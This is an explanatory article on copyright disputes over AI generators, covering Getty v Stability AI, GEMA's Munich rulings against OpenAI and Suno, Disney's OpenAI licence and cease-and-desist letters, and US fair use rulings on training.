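Getty went to trial in June 2025 with a much broader claim. By closing submissions it had dropped its claim over training, accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. It had also dropped its copyright claim over generated pictures, because Stability AI had blocked the prompts behind Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith later dismissed both claims, but she wanted the order to record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could suggest a court had ruled on them. Her judgment therefore does not decide whether training a generator in Britain infringes copyright.

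The one remaining copyright claim relied on a rule about imports in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. A person infringes by importing an "article", or distributing one in the course of business, if they know or have reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". An imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

Getty argued that Stability AI could not have made the weights without copying Getty's photographs, and that this copying would have infringed copyright if done in the UK. Getty did not allege that the weights contained any photographs. On its reading of the Act, they were still an infringing copy when they arrived in the UK because of how they had been made.

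Getty won the first of two steps in the High Court's reasoning in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The judge held that a file in cloud storage can be an article, rejecting Stability AI's argument that an article must be a physical object. She relied on the Act's definition of copying, which includes storing a work electronically "in any medium". In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but British judges normally read a statute in the light of later technology. If only physical objects counted, copyright owners would lose protection whenever someone dealt in a file instead of a disk.

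Getty lost on the second step, the meaning of "infringing copy". Both sides relied on a 2004 case about Sony games, in which the judge decided that a memory chip was an infringing copy only during the fraction of a second when it held a game's data. Getty took this to mean that only the making of the article counts. Smith concluded instead that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some moment, however briefly. Training had altered the weights, but they had never held a photograph and were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

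Her reading fits the words of the Act better. If Getty were right, a chair could be an infringing copy of a book because the carpenter had photocopied the book's plans to build it. Getty's concern about companies that copy abroad and import the benefits is legitimate, but it is a better argument for changing the law than for calling the weights a copy.

The ruling is narrower than it may seem. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures "nearly identical" to training images. But Getty had not argued that the model had memorised any of its photographs, and the judge found no evidence that it had. She did not have to decide what would follow if a photographer proved that the weights contained one of their pictures. Since she accepted that a file can be an article, that photographer would have a respectable argument under her reasoning.

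### The appeal

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She said that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on the issue and that no court had considered it before. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment had been reported by 6 December 2026.

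If Getty wins on the meaning of the Act, it will have few facts left to prove, because Smith also made findings on what Stability AI had done in case she was wrong on the law. She found that downloading the weights from the website Hugging Face counted as importing them, and that people in the UK might have done so millions of times. She also found that Stability AI knew enough to be liable, since it knew that the training data came from the web without the owners' consent and included pictures with Getty's watermark. In an email from February 2023, an employee described every model then in development as "not releasable" because of issues that included copyright.

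A victory on appeal would still not cover people who used Stable Diffusion through the DreamStudio website, because the weights stayed on servers abroad and never entered the UK. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability AI could avoid the effects of a defeat by offering only the hosted version. Midjourney, which does not release its weights, would face little risk from such a ruling unless it ran its servers in Britain. Taylor Wessing also thinks the appeal judges could reach the same result as Smith for a different reason, particularly if they consult the parliamentary debates on the 1988 Act, which Stability AI used at trial to argue that an article must be a physical object.

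A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons explained that if the judgment stands, a developer can avoid UK copyright law by training abroad, provided the finished model stores no copies.

### Song lyrics in Munich

A week after the London judgment, on 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled that a model can contain copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". GEMA argued that the language models GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics and could repeat them almost word for word, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling Of The Munich Regional Court (GEMA V OpenAI)*.

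A language model writes by giving every possible next piece of text a probability. For memorised passages, the probabilities were often close to 100%, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. If a verse has 50 pieces and the model gives each correct one a probability of 99%, it will produce the whole verse about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 20% each, it would almost never do so. Probabilities close to 100% for each correct piece in order therefore amount to a record of the verse.

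According to the law firm CMS, the Munich judges found it irrelevant that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many weights. It was enough that the model could produce them recognisably. The court counted the lyrics in the model as one reproduction and the lyrics shown to a user as another (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). Germany's text and data mining exception did not excuse the copy in the model, because a lasting copy does not help anyone analyse data.

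The same court ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". This time the judges compared the model to a JPEG picture or an MP3 recording, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Both formats discard detail to save space, but an MP3 of a song is still a copy of it. The comparison is imperfect because an MP3 file plays the same song every time, while a model reproduces a memorised song only sometimes, and only after a suitable prompt.

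The court also held that offering the model to the public infringed. A similar approach could apply to a model on a foreign server, which the British import rule does not cover.

The Freelance, a magazine for members of a British journalists' union, says the Suno ruling directly contradicts the Getty judgment. The reasoning does conflict, since Smith treated learned patterns as something different from a copy. But GEMA could show the model outputting particular songs, while Getty had disclaimed any such case. Both German rulings could still change. The Suno judgment was not yet final when the music site laut.de reported it in *KI-Urteil* (2026), and OpenAI's appeal was still pending.

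The EU's highest court may eventually settle the matter for Germany. In 2026, one of its advisers issued a non-binding opinion in *Like Company v. Google*, the court's first case about generative AI. The adviser suggested that Google could be liable for infringing responses from its chatbot Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. In *Beyond AI News Summaries*, Fernández Carballo (2026) considers the opinion a significant development.

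### "Compressed copies" in San Francisco

The US Copyright Act defines a copy broadly. Any material object counts if someone has "fixed" a work in it, using old or new technology, and if people can perceive or reproduce the work from it, with a machine if necessary. A hard drive holding a model's weights is a material object, so the dispute is about whether a picture is fixed there.

The artists suing Stability AI and Midjourney argued from the start that Stable Diffusion contains "compressed copies" of its training images. In October 2023 Judge Orrick found this too vague. He told them to explain what they meant by compression and to give facts about how the program works. If they meant that the program contains mathematical instructions for reconstructing the images, he said, they should plead that.

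The artists' new complaint quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. It also cited academic research on extracting training images from models. In August 2024 Orrick let the claims continue, finding that they could proceed at that stage even if the model contained the works only as mathematical representations. He did not yet decide whether the model reproduced images because of a glitch, as Stability AI argued, or by design, as the artists argued.

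His ruling allows the artists to argue that distributing Stable Diffusion amounts to distributing their pictures. They have not yet proved this, and their most quotable evidence, Mostaque's boast, cannot be literally true.

### What the size of the file rules out

Thomas Brox, an expert witness whose evidence Getty did not challenge, compared the size of the LAION-5B dataset with that of the weights of an early version of Stable Diffusion. The dataset is about 220 terabytes when downloaded, and the weights are 3.44 gigabytes, roughly 64,000 times smaller.

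Stability AI trained that model on about two billion of the dataset's images, so the file has room for 1.7 bytes per image, less than the space needed to store two letters of plain text. No compression method can reduce every photograph in a large and varied collection to that size and then restore them all. The theory that a model contains its whole training set is therefore wrong, and a claim that depends on it should fail.

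But the space may not be divided evenly among the images. A typical image in LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion, takes up about 38 kilobytes. A 3.44-gigabyte file could hold about 90,000 images of that size and nothing else. The 109 images that researchers extracted from Stable Diffusion would need about 4 megabytes, just over a tenth of 1% of the file. The weights are therefore too small to store every image, but they have ample room for some.

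Extraction is better evidence about those works, but a model's ability to produce a picture proves storage only if the picture did not come from the prompt. Someone who described a photograph in enough detail could get a close likeness from a model that had never trained on it. But the name "Ann Graham Lotz" does not describe the pose, lighting or background of a portrait, so when that prompt alone repeatedly returns the same portrait, those details must come from the weights.

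### One work at a time

The Munich court examined particular songs, and the technical evidence supports that approach. A model can be a copy of a photograph that appeared hundreds of times in its training data but not of one that appeared once, so a single answer for the whole model would be wrong about one of them.

If a model counts as a copy only of the works that can be extracted from it, an illustrator would have to extract their own picture, which may take thousands of attempts. This rule would also weaken the artists' proposed class action in San Francisco, because most class members probably have no copy in the weights. They would still have their claim over the copies developers made during training. Judges would also need to set a threshold, because a picture that appears once in 50 attempts when the prompt is its own caption is much more plausibly stored in the model than one that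 appears once in a billion.

The size argument applies poorly to film characters. The calculation assigns each image its own space, but a model needs only one set of patterns to draw Darth Vader's helmet in any number of pictures. Since American law protects a distinctive character separately from any particular frame, Disney could argue that the weights contain the character and that the prompt "Darth Vader" is enough to retrieve him.

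Midjourney would probably answer that the model has learned only what Vader looks like and does not store a drawing of him. That answer might succeed under Smith's reasoning but would probably fail under the Munich court's, because the model produces a recognisable Vader. Disney would also need access to the weights to make its argument convincing, and the agreement on training data does not give it that access.

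## Why did Disney license its characters to OpenAI while suing Midjourney?

Six months after Disney sued Midjourney over pictures of Darth Vader and Yoda, it agreed to let OpenAI's customers generate both characters. Copyright law allows this, since an owner can permit one company to do what it forbids another to do. Doing both also made commercial sense, because Disney wanted to decide which characters a generator could draw and on what terms, and the Midjourney suit showed other companies that they might be sued if they used its characters without permission. But in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, the video generator at the centre of the agreement, and winding down the partnership.

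### Sora's first week

OpenAI launched the Sora app at the end of September 2025 with an opt-out rule. Studios that did not want their characters in users' videos had to tell OpenAI or request takedowns. The app quickly filled with clips of SpongeBob SquarePants, Rick and Morty and characters from *South Park*, according to the animation news site Cartoon Brew. Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* that some clips showed SpongeBob as a Nazi and Pikachu as a criminal.

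An opt-out rule reverses the usual position in copyright, where others generally need the owner's permission to use a work. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said many of the character videos would infringe and that OpenAI was "opening itself up to quite a lot of copyright lawsuits", according to CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025).

Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed course. He wrote that rights-holders would get controls similar to those for people's faces, which already required the person's consent. They could specify how their characters could be used, "including not at all". He warned that some videos would still get past the controls. He also said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with rights-holders who allowed their characters to be used, though it had not worked out how.

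Altman's post dealt only with the videos that users generate. Owners could refuse to let their characters appear in those videos, but he did not mention the material that OpenAI had used to train Sora.

### The December agreement

Disney and OpenAI announced their deal on 11 December 2025. According to The Walt Disney Company, the agreement would run for three years and cover over 200 "animated, masked and creature characters" in the *Star Wars*, Marvel, Pixar and Disney catalogues, along with their costumes, vehicles and settings. Sora users would be able to put them in short videos, and ChatGPT's image generator would be able to draw them. The list included Yoda, Darth Vader, Iron Man and Deadpool, all of whom appear in the complaint against Midjourney.

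The licence excluded actors' likenesses and voices, which explains the phrase about masks and creatures. It covered Han Solo and Luke Skywalker only in animated or illustrated versions. Disney can license the design of Darth Vader's helmet without anyone else's permission, but licensing Harrison Ford's face would probably have required his consent.

Most of the planned cash would have gone from Disney to OpenAI. Disney intended to invest $1 billion and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later. It would also become a major customer, building OpenAI's models into its products and giving ChatGPT to employees. OpenAI was to pay for the characters entirely in warrants, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). The licence's value to Disney therefore depended heavily on the value of OpenAI's shares.

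OpenAI promised controls that would respect owners' rights over what its models produce. The announcement did not mention training, so it does not show whether Disney had dropped any complaint about how OpenAI built Sora.

The deal was still subject to final contracts and board approval. In February 2026 Disney was still "planning" to license the characters, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*. On 24 March OpenAI announced the end of Sora. Bloomberg's report that Disney had "agreed" to take the $1 billion stake doesn't make clear whether it ever bought the shares.

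OpenAI closed the Sora app and website on 26 April and scheduled the developer version to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Sora used a great deal of scarce computing power, and its research team would now focus on simulating the physical world for robotics, Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Copyright was not among the reasons given.

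The app had also become less popular after being downloaded more than a million times in its first week and a half. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) gives no figures for the decline, but attributes part of it to new guardrails, especially the rule against using celebrities without their consent. If that explanation is right, and also applies to characters, then people were partly attracted to Sora by material that OpenAI had no permission to offer.

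Disney kept one idea from its agreement with OpenAI, putting fan-made shorts about its characters on Disney+. In August 2026 it announced a partnership with TikTok to do this (Lang, 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*).

### Letters that did not become lawsuits

A cease-and-desist letter demands that a company stop doing something and usually implies that a lawsuit will follow if it doesn't. Midjourney and MiniMax received such demands before the studios sued them. Disney also wrote to Meta, Character.AI, Google and ByteDance, but it does not appear to have sued any of them by 6 December 2026.

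Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In September 2025 Disney wrote to the company about unauthorised chatbots based on Disney characters, and Character.AI changed how it used them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Disney later hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its head of technology, and he started on 2 October 2026. Ten days later Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, according to Lang's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that on 2 December the company named Disney the successful bidder, at $20 million, for some of its claims and a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of its technology. The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

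Disney wrote to Google in December 2025, the month of the OpenAI announcement. It accused Google of infringing on a "massive scale" and of using its strong position in AI to distribute pictures and videos of Disney's characters. Google reportedly removed dozens of AI-generated videos soon afterwards, a much smaller step than changing what its generators can produce.

The dispute with ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, involved most of Hollywood. In February 2026 ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, a video generator first available only in China. A realistic clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop spread widely. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount, Netflix and Sony all sent letters within days. The Motion Picture Association sent its own on 20 February, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist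 letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against unauthorised use "by users". The association rejected that wording, which treats users as the ones doing the copying. It replied that ByteDance itself had trained the model on the studios' works and released it without guardrails, and that "we need far more than general statements", according to a report carried by ArcaMax. US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch told ByteDance to shut Seedance 2.0 down and called its promises a "delay tactic", according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down 'Seedance 2.0'*, published by Blackburn's office.

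ByteDance reportedly suspended the worldwide release (Chen, 2026, *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs*). On 17 August 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Motion Picture Association, covering Seedance and its image generator Seedream. Both sides said newer versions of the models protected intellectual property better, and they promised to keep working on it (Piracy Monitor, 2026, *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines*). They did not publish specific details (TheWrap, *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*). Their statements did not mention payment or the training that the association had complained about in February. Outsiders can check whether ByteDance is complying only by trying the generators.

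### What a threat is worth

The letters, the licence and the lawsuits support each other, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a studio and a generator company both think the studio has a 50% chance of winning $40 million at trial, and a trial would cost each side $10 million.

- By fighting, the company expects to lose 0.5 × 40 + 10 = $30 million. Any deal that costs it less is an improvement.
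- By fighting, the studio expects to gain 0.5 × 40 − 10 = $10 million. Any deal worth more is an improvement.

The two sides should be able to agree on an amount between $10 million and $30 million. If a judge in another case then ruled that training is usually fair use, and both sides lowered their estimate of the studio's chance of winning to 20%, the range would fall to between −$2 million and $18 million. The studio would lose money on average by suing, so its threat to sue would be much less convincing.

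Suing Midjourney makes the studios' threats to other companies believable. A demand letter costs little to send, and a company that ignores one risks higher damages, although these letters have carried less weight since *Cox*. A licence shows that companies can get permission, and it may help the studios prove market harm when a court considers fair use.

The companies' responses fit this account fairly well. OpenAI changed its rule, Character.AI changed its service, Google removed some videos and ByteDance negotiated. Of these companies, the studios sued only Midjourney and MiniMax, which, according to the studios, did nothing useful. But the studios may also have avoided suing Google and ByteDance because both can afford much longer lawsuits than Midjourney can, and because the studios do business with both. Disney's partnership with TikTok came only eleven days before the ByteDance memorandum.

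### Control, or an entry fee?

One reading is that the studios accept generators but want control and payment. Disney's actions since Sora closed support the idea that it accepts them. In November 2026 it announced a multi-year partnership with Adobe to build models trained on its own characters, settings and visual styles. *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that Disney's theme park designers already use one that turns hand-drawn sketches into images. *Josh D'Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Anand, whose job is to standardise AI across the company, has met resistance from long-serving executives.

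The evidence on payment is weaker. Disney accepted warrants and offered to invest cash in OpenAI, and the ByteDance memorandum may involve no money. Disney seems to have cared more about controlling its characters than about fees.

A more suspicious reading is that licensing keeps small developers out of the market, because only large AI companies can get the licences. A small developer has no shares that Disney would want, and it can't negotiate with every studio, publisher and game company whose characters its model might draw. Filters could shut out small developers too, because a company that publishes its model's weights cannot make people who download them keep a filter on. Such a developer would find it very hard to meet the terms that ByteDance accepted.

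Midjourney fits this argument poorly because its reported revenue could have covered some kind of licence. There is also no public sign that Disney refused a licence to a small company that asked for one. The entry fee is better seen as a likely effect of the studios winning than as their reason for suing. It would still be a real cost, mostly for companies that are not part of the lawsuits.

### The people who are not at the table

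Actors, writers and illustrators had no part in the OpenAI agreement or the ByteDance memorandum, but they side with the studios against unlicensed generators. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, condemned Seedance's "blatant infringement" and its unauthorised use of members' voices and faces, according to a news-agency report carried by LexisNexis. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes SAG-AFTRA and the Directors Guild of America, urged the authorities to use "every legal tool" to stop what it called wholesale theft.

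The interests of studios and the people who create their work diverge once a studio grants a licence. In the United States a studio normally owns the characters that its employees design, so an animator who drew one of the 200 licensed characters gets a share of the proceeds only if a contract provides for it. When Disney announced the OpenAI agreement, the Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, objected that the deal appeared to sanction the theft of its members' work. Actors were better protected because the licence excluded their faces and voices, but this also meant that OpenAI had nothing to pay them for.

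Some objections are about lost jobs rather than permission. In *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*, Lang (2026) contrasts Disney's spending on AI with its layoffs and cost-cutting elsewhere. Disney owns the characters that the Adobe models learn from, so a concept artist who loses work to those models has no copyright claim. Ortutay (2026) quotes a leading screenwriter who reacted to Seedance by saying "it's likely over for us". A licence would make Seedance lawful but would not reduce the threat to that writer's job.

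## Is training on films without permission fair use?

No court had ruled on fair use for an image or video generator in any case reported by 6 December 2026. The American rulings on AI training so far concern books and legal research, and the judges disagree, so some of the precedents help Midjourney and others hurt it.

Apart from fair use, the company has few defenses to the training claim. If the studios' experts find films in its datasets, it can hardly deny copying them. It would have to show that the copying was fair, given the purpose of the copying, the nature of the films, the amount copied and the effect on the films' market.

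### The rulings on books and legal research

Three authors brought *Bartz v. Anthropic* over the training of the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate websites, and had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He held that the scanning was also fair use, because Anthropic had paid for those books and only changed their format. He did not extend fair use to the pirated books, which Anthropic had kept as a permanent library. The claims over the pirated books headed for trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025), and Anthropic later settled them.

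Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same San Francisco court, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued because Meta trained its Llama models on books from pirate sites. Chhabria thought that training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, but that these authors had lost because they made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. His ruling applies only to those thirteen authors.

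Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It first asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, but Thomson Reuters refused, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Ross then bought about 25,000 training memos from a contractor, whose writers had based many of the questions in them on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Westlaw's editors. In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas left most of the dispute to a jury, but he reversed himself in February 2025. His *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) held that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes and that the copying was not fair use.

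The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the trial judge's ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves wrote in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had advertised its service as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched to it.

| Factor | *Bartz* (training copies only) | *Kadrey* | *Ross* (trial court, 2025) |
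|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Meta | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Favoured the authors | Favoured the authors | Favoured Ross |
| Amount used | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Meta | Favoured Ross |
| Market effect | Favoured Anthropic | Favoured Meta | Favoured Thomson Reuters |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Whoever won on purpose and market effect won the case each time.

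Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing passages. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, she went out of her way to make this clear, but copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test her reasoning almost at once. Rights-holders soon argued that the ruling helps them against generative AI companies, as in Madigan's (2026) *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, an association of copyright owners. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance called the ruling a disservice to fair use.

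The decision binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not in California, where the studios are suing. Getty moved its case against Stability AI out of Delaware thirteen months before the ruling, so it cannot rely on the decision as binding precedent.

### What the copying is for

The leading case on the purpose of a use is *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. In 1984 Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to let an artist use her portrait of Prince as the reference for one illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a series from it. After Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another picture from the series to the magazine's owner for $10,000, and Goldsmith got nothing.

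Seven justices sided with Goldsmith. Her photograph and the licensed picture both illustrated magazine stories about Prince, and the foundation's use was commercial. In that situation, the first fair use factor will probably count against the copier unless there is some other justification for copying. A new style or message is not enough by itself.

In Warhol v. Goldsmith, the Supreme Court ruled only on the 2016 licence of Warhol's image of Prince and took no position on whether he had been entitled to make the series. A judge who follows that approach should consider training and outputs separately, which could help Midjourney on training and hurt it on outputs. Nobody looks at the copies made during training, but a picture of Darth Vader made for a subscriber's poster has much the same purpose as one that Disney licenses for a poster.

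The studios will want the judge to focus on Midjourney's purpose in training, which was to sell pictures. The Third Circuit reasoned this way about Ross. It accepted that training on headnotes was slightly different from displaying them, but called the use "minimally transformative at best" because Ross had trained "for the benefit of its legal-research platform", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). Midjourney has a better case on this point because Ross built a substitute for the product it copied, while Midjourney's subscribers may want images unrelated to the studios' films, such as a logo or a bedroom design.

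#### Learning like an artist

David Holz gave the popular version of Midjourney's defence to the Associated Press in December 2022. He said people may look at someone's picture, learn from it and make a similar one, and that if AI learns like people, it should be allowed to do the same, as long as the images "come out differently". Many of the pictures in the studios' complaint did not meet that condition.

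Alsup accepted an argument close to Holz's. He compared Claude to a reader who wants to become a writer, and noted that nobody pays again each time they recall a book. Anthropic has since used the comparison in its dispute with music publishers over song lyrics (Konnath, 2026, *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*).

The U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning in its May 2025 report. People keep imperfect impressions of what they have seen, while a developer makes perfect copies that a computer can analyse almost instantly. The Office also thought the comparison was mistaken because people aren't free to copy whatever they want to learn from. A student may not copy every book in a library, and has to buy or borrow them instead. An art student also may not download a pirated copy of *The Empire Strikes Back* to study its lighting.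 A trained artist who sells paintings of Minions infringes, however the artist learned to paint.

So the comparison with people is a weak legal argument, even if it describes something real about how models work. Midjourney has better ones.

#### Copying to get at what nobody owns

In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit held that it was fair use for Accolade to copy Sega's game code to find out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court reasoned that copying the code was the only way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect, and that Accolade then wrote its own games. Midjourney can argue that it likewise copied pictures to learn facts nobody owns, such as how fur catches the light or how a cape falls.

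The argument that training takes only unprotected facts from films, which relies on *Sega v. Accolade*, depends on what the generator produces. Accolade copied Sega's games to learn how to make compatible games of its own, and its customers did not receive Sega's games. If Midjourney's customers receive images of Sulley, the *Monsters, Inc.* character, the company has taken more from Disney's films than facts such as how fur looks.

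Image search is another possible comparison. Holz told the Associated Press that his service was "kind of like a search engine", and the Ninth Circuit has twice held that search engines may copy pictures to show thumbnails in their results. Those thumbnails helped people find the originals, whereas a generated image of Spider-Man does not direct viewers to Disney. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues more broadly in a brief against OpenAI that the search and software rulings are different from AI training, and that *Warhol* has significantly undermined the older fair use decisions AI companies cite. This slightly overstates *Warhol*'s effect, since the Supreme Court did not overrule the Ninth Circuit's search cases.

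The Copyright Office thought that training a general model on a large, varied dataset would often be transformative, but that how transformative it is depends on what the developer does with the model. It gave the example of an audio model trained on recordings. Using the model to remove distortion is quite different from what the recordings were for, but using it to generate new recordings for people to enjoy is much closer. A film generator resembles the second use, which makes its training less transformative. This applies more strongly to MiniMax's Hailuo, with its Hollywood slogan, than to Midjourney.

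### Films as works

Midjourney will probably lose the second factor, the nature of the copyrighted work, because films are among the most creative works, unlike the headnotes that Bibas assessed. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Court Rules That Developer's Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI* explains that he counted this factor for Ross but observed that it has rarely decided a fair use dispute. Authors won this factor in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* but still lost on whether training was fair use.

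### How much Midjourney took

Midjourney can truthfully say that any one film is a tiny fraction of its training data. Even if the company trained on all 172,800 frames of a two-hour film, they would make up less than 0.01% of two billion images.

The third factor, however, concerns how much of the *plaintiff's* work the defendant took, which in this example is all of it. Judges established in 1936, in a case MGM lost over a film based on someone else's play, that a plagiarist gets no credit for the parts that are original. The importance of what the defendant took also counts. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled against *The Nation* magazine, which had quoted about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of some 200,000 words, because they were the most interesting part.

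If the experts in the Midjourney case find that the company trained only on publicity stills, it copied only a few frames from each film. It may still have copied a character's whole design, since one good still shows Darth Vader's entire costume.

Copying entire works did not defeat Anthropic's or Meta's fair use defence of training. Both judges asked whether the amount copied was reasonable for the purpose, and training a language model takes a great deal of complete text. Judge Bibas looked instead at how much of the copied material reached the public. Ross's users never saw the headnotes, so the amount factor favoured Ross even though it had copied thousands of them.

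Midjourney's lack of character filters could damage its training defence as well as its position on outputs. Alsup gave weight to Anthropic's software for keeping infringing text from reaching Claude's users, and said that the authors would have had a different case if users had seen infringing outputs. The Copyright Office also thought that effective limits on outputs should make copying whole works easier to excuse. Midjourney could add character filters now, but a judge would have to decide how much they should count in assessing the versions already sold.

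### Harm to the market

Judges often treat the fourth factor, market harm, as the most important. The studios can try to prove this harm in three ways, and the evidence for each differs a lot.

#### Pictures that replace licensed pictures

The market for a film includes adaptations that its owner would normally make or license. Lucasfilm, which Disney bought in 2012, has licensed Yoda merchandise for more than forty years, including posters, T-shirts and toys. Few people would skip a *Star Wars* film because they had generated a picture of Yoda, but a subscriber who prints one might otherwise have bought some of that merchandise.

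Midjourney can plausibly answer that most such pictures are jokes or experiments that nobody would have paid Disney for. The 385-job samples of subscribers' pictures also matter here because they will give some idea of how many pictures look like merchandise.

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had no comparable outputs to show. Users could not get their books out of Claude or Llama, so neither judge had to weigh that kind of substitution. This difference is the strongest reason to think the two rulings may not apply to the studios' case. It directly supports the claim over outputs but helps less with the claim over training, because Midjourney could argue that the harm comes from particular pictures and that filters would prevent it.

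#### Dilution

Chhabria described a broader kind of harm called market dilution. A generator can produce so many competing works, so cheaply, that human authors earn less even when no output copies their work.

Suppose, for example, that publishers spend $10 million a year on fantasy book covers, split equally among 1,000 illustrators, or $10,000 each. If publishers then use generated covers for 40% of the work, each illustrator gets $6,000, even if none of the generated covers resembles any illustrator's painting.

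Alsup had dismissed the idea two days earlier. He thought the authors might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing books, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria replied in his ruling that teaching children is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in very little time.

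Both sides of the dilution debate have a point. Disney cannot sue another studio for making a better space film, and a rule against dilution sounds like a rule against competition. But the fourth fair use factor concerns the effect of the defendant's copying, and there would be fewer rival works if the developer had not copied. The Copyright Office acknowledged that the theory was uncharted territory but thought the wording of the Copyright Act covered it. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity also argued for the theory in the Ross appeal before the Third Circuit, in a brief backed by a screenwriters' union.

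The market dilution theory would help Sarah Andersen more than Disney. Judge Chhabria doubted that generated novels would hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but thought they could keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. Generated images are likewise less of a threat to an established character like Darth Vader than to an illustrator who lives on commissions. Since copyright does not protect style, dilution may be the main harm that the artists suing in San Francisco can show. They will need figures to prove it. The authors who sued Meta had almost no evidence to counter its expert evidence that Llama had not reduced their sales.

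#### Lost licence fees

The studios' third argument is that Midjourney should have paid to train, so they lost the fee. The objection is that this is circular:

1. A lost fee counts as harm only if Midjourney owed one.
2. Midjourney owed a fee only if it needed permission.
3. It needed permission only if its copying was not fair use.
4. Counting the fee as evidence against fair use therefore assumes the conclusion.

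The argument that unpaid licence fees are market harm would defeat every fair use defendant if it had no limit, because none of them has paid. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York limited the argument in a case about scientists at the oil company Texaco who had photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Companies could already buy photocopying licences for many journals through a clearing house, so Texaco's failure to pay counted against it.

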